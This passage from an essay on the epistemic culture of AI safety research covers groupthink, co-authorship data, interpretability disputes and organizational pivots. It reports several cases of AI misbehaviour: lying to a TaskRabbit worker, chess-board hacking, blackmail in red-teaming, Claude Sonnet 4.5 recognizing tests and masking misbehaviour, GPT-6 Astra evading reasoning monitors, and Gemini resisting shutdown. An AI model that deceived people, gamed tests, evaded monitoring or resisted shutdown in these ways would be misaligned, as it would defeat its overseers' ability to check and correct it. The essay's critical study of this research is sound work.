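The model also leaves out some things that would protect AI safety from dropping good ideas too early. Nobody joins Zollman's groups after the start, whereas a large share of safety researchers are recent arrivals, and some of them may try what others have given up. Work on the established method can also produce evidence about a rival, which the model rules out. And when a company releases a much stronger AI model, researchers have a reason to repeat old experiments. Open publishing may still make safety researchers drop good ideas too early, but the simulations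 are weak evidence that this happens often.

### Sharing opinions without the evidence

In Zollman's model, researchers see one another's data. On a forum, people also share verdicts without the evidence behind them, for instance by voting on a post or commenting that an agenda is a dead end. Economists have shown with models of information cascades that such verdicts can mislead a group even if everyone reasons well.

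Zollman's review explains the idea with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first person draws two red marbles and one blue, and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red. She knows that the first person saw at least two red marbles, so their combined draws are either three of each colour or four red and two blue, and she also says "red". The third and fourth people each draw two blue and one red, but they have heard only "red", so they say "red" too.

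Together the four have drawn seven blue marbles and five red ones, so they would have said "blue" if they had shown each other the marbles. Everyone who comes later hears four people agreeing, though only the first announcement carries much information.

Laboratory groups make roughly this mistake, according to the review. Some participants trust their own draw over the announcements, which helps those who come after them. A safety researcher who posts an experiment with its data, even a failed one, similarly gives others new evidence. A researcher who reads what well-known people think and then posts only an opinion adds little more than the fourth person did. Forum discussions contain plenty of both, but nobody seems to have measured the proportions. So the risk that open publishing spreads one outlook probably depends less on how many people read a post than on whether it includes the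 evidence they would need to disagree with it.

### Who writes with whom

Free access doesn't mean that people use each other's work. AI ethics, a neighbouring field, studies harms such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. Its papers are mostly as easy to find as those on AI safety, but researchers in the two fields rarely work together.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of these links joined authors within the same field. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by a chain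 of five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

The paper claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between AI safety and AI ethics, but the table behind this claim ranks authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among researchers, the top 5% still lie on 86.4% of the routes. A few people with many co-authors would connect almost any two groups in this network, so the figure is weak evidence about the divide between safety and ethics.

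The divide looks smaller on two other measures. About half of the 4,564 authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors could reach each other in five steps, a lower share than for pairs that cross the divide. Part of the distance therefore comes from ethics researchers being loosely connected to one another.

The study also covers a different population from the AI safety field. Roytburg and Miller left out forum posts, and they left out preprints because these are not peer reviewed, could lead to the same paper being counted twice, and would be hard to collect without bias. A Berkeley researcher who publishes only on LessWrong therefore doesn't appear, while an academic who works on robust image classifiers may count as a safety author. Given the reasons Krueger heard for avoiding conferences, the missing people probably work with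 outsiders even less than those in the data, but the study has no data to confirm this.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) study the AI safety field more directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 prominent safety labs and researchers. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

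They also had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the concerns of both, and 95.4% of papers were rated "disengaged". This is less bad than it sounds, because a paper that cites the other field only in passing still counts as disengaged, and someone testing a new interpretability method has little reason to discuss the relationship between the two fields. The scores are also uncertain. The two researchers' own scores for a sample agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

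Still, the two fields share enough problems for the separation to do harm. For example, researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions and worry about unreliable benchmarks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that when two fields work in parallel, one may rediscover what the other already knows. They also note that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which they see as an advantage. AI ethics may be the nearest thing AI safety has to what Japan was for Detroit, a group with its own methods that would not make the same mistakes. Safety researchers benefit from that only if they notice when the other group gets something right.

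### Whether more hubs would help

Some people in the field want to open shared offices in more cities, such as Seattle or Montreal. They worry about groupthink and point out that the Bay Area and London already have different priorities, which leads to useful debate. Others reply that the field benefits from concentration, and that the people who could run a new hub well have more valuable things to do.

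Members of a new hub would read the same papers as everyone else but miss much of the conversation in Berkeley and London. They would hear later about unfinished drafts and failed experiments, and might waste months repeating those experiments. Regular visits would partly make up for this.

The benefit of a regional hub is harder to judge. A hub adds variety only if its members discuss ideas among themselves before adopting the consensus from elsewhere. If they spend much of their time on LessWrong, they may think like people in Berkeley despite living far away. Distance kept industrial regions different because their knowledge was hard to move, but most knowledge in AI safety is not.

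A hub could make more difference through the people it attracts. Someone with 15 years in aviation safety or hospital software may be unwilling to move a family to California, but might join an office nearby. They would bring knowledge that isn't on the forums, and colleagues in the same office would pick it up quickly. A hub that mainly houses remote employees of Berkeley organizations would add much less variety of knowledge, though it might be easier to fill.

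Separation can also go too far. In the simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, some networks split into disconnected groups, and people in one group could not correct the mistakes of another. There is little danger of this while researchers publish online, but there would be if a hub's best work stayed in private drafts or a company's reviewers held it back.

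## Shared framings of the problem

Moving to another city does little to change how researchers think if they learned the subject from the same essays. People in the Ruhr shared a belief that coal always recovered from a slump, having seen it recover twice. AI safety researchers have no market to misjudge, but much of their evidence about AI systems can be interpreted in more than one way, so a shared assumption can go unchallenged.

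### How a shared view hardens

Cognitive lock-in usually starts when a few people invent useful terms for a problem that others haven't described. The terms catch on because they save time. In AI safety, for example, "scheming" is short for an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want. If an early prediction then comes true, or prominent people take up the idea, those who use the vocabulary gain standing. Newcomers learn the subject from them and sort what they see into the same categories.

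The harm comes when researchers stop counting evidence against the view. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is scheming, and the model then passes a test for scheming. If she expects a harmless model to pass 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, her estimate falls to about 57%. If she instead thinks a scheming model would recognize the test and also pass 90% of the time, her estimate stays at 80%, however many such tests the model passes.

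She may be right, since language models can often distinguish test conversations from real ones. Reinterpreting awkward evidence is sometimes good science, so cognitive lock-in is hard to diagnose from outside. A better warning sign is that she can explain either result equally well and has never said what would change her mind.

### Where newcomers learn the framing

Many people in the field came to it through the same few authors. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with drawing them in. Those writings include a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Others began with *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

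*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The groups include effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and people who study threats to humanity's survival. The paper describes four activities that sustain the community: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career after following forum debates, and ends up building language models at a technology company. Ahmed and colleagues think many real careers look much like this.

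The study shows how a framing can spread, but it can't show that framings spread more strongly in AI safety than in other fields. It was meant to describe a single community, and it mostly leaves out parallel ones, such as AI ethics. Relying on a few shared texts is not unique to AI safety, since economics students also learn from a handful of textbooks.

Introductory courses are probably the most efficient way to spread these framings. The researcher Richard Ngo drew up the reading list for the best-known course in 2021, and student groups at many universities adopted it. Participants discuss the same texts each week, often with a leader who recently took the course. In about two months they learn a working vocabulary and the objections on the reading list, and few look for other objections.

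Three months is barely enough time to finish a fellowship project, so fellows have little reason to spend it asking whether their mentor chose the right question. On LessWrong, votes from members with more karma (points awarded by other members) can count for more, which gives established members more influence over what newcomers see first. But readers can vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which gives unpopular arguments a better chance.

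Prizes can reinforce a shared framing or challenge it. A prize for solving a stated problem attracts people who accept the way it is stated. But in 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many in the field believed. Donors also publish lists of topics they want to fund. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research covered 21 areas, a broad range, but applicants still had an incentive to describe their ideas in its terms.

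Even the field's name frames the problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how people in the field talk, since researchers tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause. A researcher who studies faulty medical software would be working on AI safety under the simple definition, but she might not feel that the field's courses and grants were meant for her.

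This evidence shows that the field can spread a framing widely, but not whether the framing has done any damage.

### Scheming and the chimpanzees

The most detailed case that shared framings have done damage comes from inside the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. All twelve authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

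Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a human child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase of her own. Other researchers reported similar feats, and by 1978 many linguists and primatologists expected a breakthrough. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for one too and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he documented every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders withdrew.

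Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming often repeats these mistakes. In their view, many of its claims rest on anecdotes, studies often lack control conditions, researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming, and they describe models as having beliefs and intentions that the experiments don't establish. Summerfield and colleagues add that not every criticism applies to every paper.

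In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and lied to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also covered moves that were merely unexpected, which may just be bad moves.

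Summerfield and his co-authors also suspect that menacing stories account for much of the alarm. Some experimenters order a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If it wavers, readers hear that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. They propose this comparison but did not run it.

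They attribute these faults to framing. They write that most of the scheming papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, and that concerned researchers may over-interpret what they see. They did not count the authors, so the claim about authorship is an impression. Their criticisms of particular experiments are stronger because anyone can check them against the papers.

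A researcher who worked on four of the criticized papers accepted much of this and welcomed the call for rigour, but argued that the need for controls depends on an experiment's purpose. Controls matter a great deal for estimating how often models misbehave. In red-teaming, where testers look for any case in which a model breaks its rules, one case is enough. One disputed experiment, in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, was red-teaming and was prominently labelled as such. The researcher also rejected the complaint about mental language. Deception means trying to make someone believe what you think is false, so it's hard to study without talking about beliefs.

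Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison fails in one respect, because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. A negative result on a 2025 model is weak evidence about its successors. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents also involved a real company's systems, so an invented story can't explain it, although it doesn't show whether the agents had hidden goals.

The paper offers evidence both for and against lock-in. It documents loose standards that a shared worry could explain. But the critics work at one of the field's main employers, and at least one of the people they criticized agreed with much of the criticism. A count of how many later scheming studies used better controls would be stronger evidence, but nobody seems to have made one.

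### The dispute over interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field has put too much into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by tracing its individual neurons and circuits.

Part of the argument is that a large model's learned settings take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. A summary that short has to leave out rare cases, where much of the danger lies. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should start from larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking molecules.

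The rest of the evidence comes from past results in interpretability research. In one 2020 test, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a model supposedly relied on, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in what activated a single neuron of a language model, but the pattern vanished when they used different text. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing one skill in a large model, and its explanation held up less well after a slight change in the format of the task. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

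These are published results, though Hendrycks and Hiscott picked them to support their argument. Their account of why researchers persist is opinion, blaming a taste for tidy explanations and "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" without offering a survey or funding figures. Hendrycks also has a stake in the outcome, because he helped develop a rival approach, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics quoted by Transformer, gave more mundane reasons for the topic's appeal in 2024, namely that students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza.

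Supporters of interpretability have an argument that doesn't depend on its track record. If a model could behave well whenever it detects a test, watching its behaviour can't rule out deception, but examining its internals might. Amodei adds that without interpretability people can't judge whether AI systems are sentient, and that it has begun to help scientists understand patterns AI finds in biological data.

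Research with a low chance of success can still deserve a share of a field's effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't ask researchers to stop working on interpretability altogether, so the dispute is over how large its share should be. McAleese counts at least 100 of roughly 600 technical staff working on interpretability, or about a sixth. That may be too many, but most of the field works on something else, and at least one large team, at Google DeepMind, responded to bad results by moving away from sparse autoencoders.

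### How much researchers disagree

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the non-profit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, nine said it had relied too much on abstract arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four saw too little independent thinking. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people are "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

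The same interviews are also the best evidence for the opposite view. The nine people who complain about the founders' arguments are insiders who don't fully accept them. McLean found more disagreement than he expected. Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes power, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner said that its assumptions no longer fit, because language models usually interpret requests as people intend them. Nora Belrose worried more about extreme inequality, and Gillian Hadfield about a collapse of trust in institutions such as banks and courts. Six favoured interpretability research and two opposed it.

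These data are weak. McLean says that the sample isn't representative. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement, and nobody from MIRI was available, which would hide some. Not every topic came up in every interview, so silence on a topic didn't mean dissent. Most importantly, everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so they could disagree strongly about methods while sharing an assumption that none of them thought to question.

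Complaints about a "Berkeley bubble" concern assumptions of that kind. Critics within the field argue that its social centre is so uniform in politics, class and outlook that it overlooks natural allies. Classical liberals, for example, might respond to a warning about an unaccountable central planner, but they mostly hear about paperclips and cosmic stakes. These critics are offering opinions based on personal experience and a few examples, and they acknowledge exceptions. Their argument is also more about persuasion than research, although people who never meet a group may miss its objections as well as its support.

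Shared terms are also useful. Noah Siegel told McLean that the field's jargon puts outsiders off but that shorthand speeds up discussion. Researchers who had to define "scheming" in every conversation would get less done. Shared terms cause problems mainly when they assume a conclusion, as when a label for a test result implies an intention that the test didn't measure.

### Alzheimer's disease and amyloid

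Medical research is a closer match for this worry than Detroit, because the people involved were also scientists who depended on grants and on one another's judgement. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid builds up in the brain, and that the loss of nerve cells and memory follows. The idea guided much of the search for a treatment over the next three decades.

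Critics of the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease say that its supporters shut out alternatives. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the health news site STAT, and her headline called the supporters a "cabal". Scientists with other ideas told her that the supporters had influenced who got grants, jobs, conference slots and space in leading journals.

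The interviews are good evidence that many people felt shut out, but weaker evidence that amyloid's dominance delayed a cure, because rejected scientists tend to blame reviewers whether or not their ideas were good. Researchers did run large trials of some rival ideas, testing anti-inflammatory drugs, oestrogen and statins, and none of them worked. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong counted 244 compounds in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012, and regulators approved one of them.

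Another scandal has less bearing on the theory than headlines suggested. In 2022 *Science* reported signs of doctored images in an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid, which *Nature* retracted in 2024. Defenders reply that the hypothesis never rested on that paper, and their main evidence is genetic. Rare mutations that alter amyloid production cause the disease early in life, people with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of the relevant gene and often develop the disease, and a rare variant that lowers amyloid production seems to protect against it.

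The drug trials show how hard it is to judge a reinterpreted result. When early amyloid drugs failed, supporters said that patients had received them too late and that some hadn't had much amyloid. Researchers then gave one of the drugs, solanezumab, to people who had amyloid but no symptoms. When it failed again in 2023, supporters pointed out that it doesn't clear existing plaques. By then this sounded like an excuse, but lecanemab, which does clear them, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of 1,795 people with early disease. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors dispute whether patients would notice it. Some patients had brain swelling or bleeding.

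Amyloid researchers therefore seem to have been partly right, but may still have taken too large a share of the money and attention. AI safety could make the same mistake with a framing that is broadly correct, and would have a harder time finding out. Alzheimer's researchers eventually got an answer from randomized trials, about thirty years after the hypothesis was proposed, but safety researchers have no equivalent trial to test whether their work prevents a catastrophe.

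### What a fair test would involve

It would be better to test whether joining the field narrows people's views and whether contrary evidence gets a fair hearing than to count how often researchers use the same words, since physicists also share a vocabulary.

The first part could use the fellowships' admissions decisions. MATS turns away most applicants, and those just below the cut-off probably resemble those just above it. Someone could survey both groups about the main risks and the most promising research before the programme, and again a year later. If the fellows' answers converged more than the others', the programme would be the likely cause. The fellows might also converge because they had learned, so the survey should include questions that events will settle within a year or two. It would be a bad sign if the fellows' answers converged without becoming more accurate.

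A 1977 psychology study offers a model for the second part. Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results, and they rated the methods lower when the results contradicted their own outlook. Someone could try this with safety researchers, using an experiment that finds scheming in one version and none in the other. Repeating the study with reviewers from general machine learning would show whether any bias was specific to AI safety.

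Before a major experiment, researchers could also write down which results would make them drop an agenda. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis would have been easier to judge if they had said before the solanezumab trial whether its failure would count against the hypothesis.

### A proposed code for research

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, while safety researchers have to show that rare, disastrous failures won't happen. He wants researchers to provide stronger evidence when the potential harm is more severe, as in aviation. His proposed code has eight principles, a scoring system that conferences, donors and laboratories could apply, and rules on how much to disclose when details might be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

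Navaie supports it with a pilot study of ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8%, so Navaie concludes that independent checks can't be common.

That goes a little too far. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because other teams need to read it first. Counting replications a few years later would be fairer. Navaie plans to study at least 30 papers with a second coder, and has not yet compared the results with those of ordinary machine learning papers.

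The code would probably help with the faults in the scheming studies. An outside check could have caught the missing details in the TaskRabbit story before it spread. The code would do less about cognitive lock-in, since a team can document a study perfectly and still ask the wrong question. Independent checkers would help most if they came from outside the field, because two Berkeley organizations checking each other's work may share the same blind spot.

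One of Navaie's own remarks shows how a framing can get into the rules for judging evidence. He writes that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing may be evidence of deception. But a researcher's estimate of the probability of deception before a test must equal the average of her possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If she starts at 80%, expects a pass half the time and would move to 85% after one, she must move to 75% after a failure. Failing a test for deception shouldn't reassure her, so a pass can't generally be evidence of deception and can at most leave her estimate unchanged. Navaie also asks researchers to treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, which is a better rule, provided that they also apply it to claims of danger.

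The code would also be hard to adopt. Navaie recognizes that a group that follows it alone takes on extra work while its rivals publish faster, so he looks to institutions to adopt it together. If donors or conferences required it, the extra work would fall hardest on small teams and newcomers, who are also the most likely to bring a different framing. Navaie's proposal to apply the code in tiers could spare them some of that work.

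## A research problem that keeps changing

Mine managers in the Ruhr misread the fall in coal sales, but they could not miss it, because it showed in every mine's own figures. Subsidies then removed much of the pressure to respond. If a mine spends 100 marks to dig a tonne of coal that sells for 80, its owner must soon change something or close. With a government subsidy of 25 marks a tonne, the owner earns 5 and can carry on. Past profits have a similar effect, because a carmaker with plenty of cash can lose customers for years before it runs short.

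AI safety researchers can't learn from falling sales, because the people their work is meant to benefit don't buy it. They have to learn from how AI models behave, from accidents and from predictions that turn out wrong, all of which are harder to interpret than a fall in orders. A year without a catastrophe could mean that safety work is succeeding or that models can't cause one yet.

A steelmaker whose products fail loses customers, but the AI safety field may get more money after a failure. If safety methods fail and an AI system does serious harm, governments and donors will probably spend more on AI safety, and some of that money is likely to go to the teams whose methods failed.

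### A test result that looked too good

Researchers can still learn a lot from a model's behaviour if they are skeptical of good test results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognizing tests and subtracted it. When they ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8%.

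Anthropic caught this while checking the model for release. A less careful company could have published the 0%, and no customer would have complained. It is harder to tell whether signals like this change what people work on, but a few organizations have described their changes of direction in enough detail to check.

### MIRI's turn to public advocacy

MIRI has changed direction several times. According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI 2024), Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on how to make such AI safe.

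In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. In December 2019 it described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to new experiments. People therefore started moving about a year after MIRI first publicly expressed disappointment.

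Soares mostly attributed this change to a sense that the work was going too slowly, and no outside event prompted it. He couldn't say whether the theory was wrong, the staff had done the work badly or the problem was too hard. MIRI kept most of the research private, so few outsiders could have warned it sooner. Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, the year its leaders lost hope in the programme.

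MIRI took much longer to settle on something else. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, turned to policy and public communication in 2023, and hired and trained staff for the new work in 2024. Its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024), shows that yearly spending fell only about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2024, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Like a carmaker's past profits, these reserves gave it time. They also let it choose a plan before it knew whether its old donors would pay for it, which is probably better than first finding out what they would fund.

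Outside events had more to do with the new plan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, which made a technical solution in time seem less likely. Politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI changed its strategy that year. One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term.

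MIRI's conclusions have changed less than its activities. In her *Asterisk* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Clara Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had long doubted neural networks, and that the core argument stayed the same after they became the basis of modern AI. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025), an employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, and that systems nobody fully understands make it stronger. The reply is coherent, but supporters of an argument that holds for every kind of AI will rarely have reason to revise it when the technology changes. The same employee thought MIRI's big research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

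### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which extract readable parts from a model's internal activity. The team judged them mostly by how accurately those parts could reproduce that activity. Scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the method useful. Similarly, a mine can raise its output per shift while losing customers.

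The team then tried the method on a practical task, recognizing harmful requests even when users disguise them. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of a model's internal activity. They trained both on some kinds of disguise and tested them on others. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A classifier that used a single part from the autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 parts could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

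The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to find and remove flaws in the data that might have misled the linear probe. Smith and colleagues also wrote that this result alone would not have been enough to change their direction. They relied on several similar results, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Two of that paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, are on the DeepMind team, so it was not a fully independent check.

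The team stepped back from basic work on the method in March. Nanda, who leads the team, announced a broader change on 30 November and described it the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems where it can measure progress with a practical task. It says it made the change over the course of the year, so some people must have moved before the November announcement, but it has not said how many.

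The delay looks longer if we measure it from the first criticism. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic wrote that he had doubted the approach for years and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. But anyone who doubts a popular method from the start will look right if it disappoints, and the DeepMind team had better evidence in 2025 than its critics had earlier.

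Results since then are mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data for which the right answer was known. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true parts, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This supports the DeepMind team's complaint that it had used the wrong measure. By contrast, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports autoencoders that can beat simple methods at changing a model's behaviour. The DeepMind team has kept autoencoders as a tool, so it can use results like this without returning to its old agenda.

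One team's change doesn't redirect the whole field. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, this kind of interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and at least some OpenAI researchers still pursue the ambitious version.

### The growth of evaluations

Evaluations grew mainly because people saw an opportunity. *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April 2026, describes a plan, as of 2024, to steer talented people into evaluations to buy time. Its author associates the plan mostly with people at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. Test results could persuade politicians to act, and a company could only promise precautions against a dangerous capability if someone could detect it. The author thinks people largely carried out the plan.

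METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit otherwise known for theoretical work. But nobody seems to have published yearly figures for staff or funding in evaluations, so the delay can't be measured as it can for MIRI. McAleese's count of at least 100 people working on evaluations covers only one year.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested, which is a warning for this agenda. If models can recognize tests, evaluators need to spend more of their time checking whether their results are valid. Nobody has published figures that show whether evaluators are doing this.

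### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI admits in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to a "substantial decrease" in how well it can monitor the model's reasoning.

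OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives reasons to interpret these findings cautiously. They come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. Evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary text. Astra was also less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

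Some outsiders worry more about later models. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which a model passes its work through the same layers several times and can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune in September that they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

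Researchers in the field gave this warning a year early, but they couldn't act on it alone because AI companies decide how to build their models. A safety team that relies on readable reasoning is like a parts maker whose customer redesigns the machine. The team's agenda could become obsolete however well it does the work.

The problem affects newer agendas too. The DeepMind team now advises researchers to try simple methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning. The team did this when Google's Gemini model resisted shutdown in an experiment. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions, and when the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This method may not work on a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it down.

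### AI systems that do alignment research

Anthropic's study of automated researchers raises the separate question of whether people still need to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measured, such as deception and flattering the user. They asked AI agents to propose training methods and data that would improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks without making it much less capable.

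The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

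The comparison with humans is less impressive than it looks. The agents refined their methods through repeated testing, and it isn't clear that the human ideas were refined the same way. People also chose the ten failures and built the benchmarks, which may be most of the work in a new area. The first release was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title makes a narrower claim.

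Good scores on deception benchmarks could also mean that a model has learned to recognize a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The extra tests make this less likely, but a model might recognize those too.

If the results hold up, safety researchers who improve scores on existing benchmarks will soon have cheap competition, the field's closest equivalent to imported coal. They can respond by working on failures that nobody knows how to measure yet, but that work is harder, and showing that it has succeeded takes longer.

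### Whether new models break old habits

A problem that changes this fast should make an old framing hard to keep. GPT-4 helped change MIRI's strategy, and Anthropic's testers could no longer trust tests that their model recognized. The DeepMind team cites the richer behaviour of recent models as one of its main reasons for changing direction. Models now show hints of scheming and can tell when people are testing them, so researchers can study both behaviours directly. The Ruhr's managers had no similar reason to rethink their framing, because coal was the same in 1970 as in 1957.

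But people can also form a habit of studying whatever is newest. The DeepMind team advises researchers to watch for new behaviour in the latest models and be the first to investigate it, because discoveries are easiest in unexplored topics. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working. David Krueger told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is less relevant if they lack access to the best models. Jacob Hilton said that people who expect human-level AI to take off within two years may feel they can't spend time writing papers.

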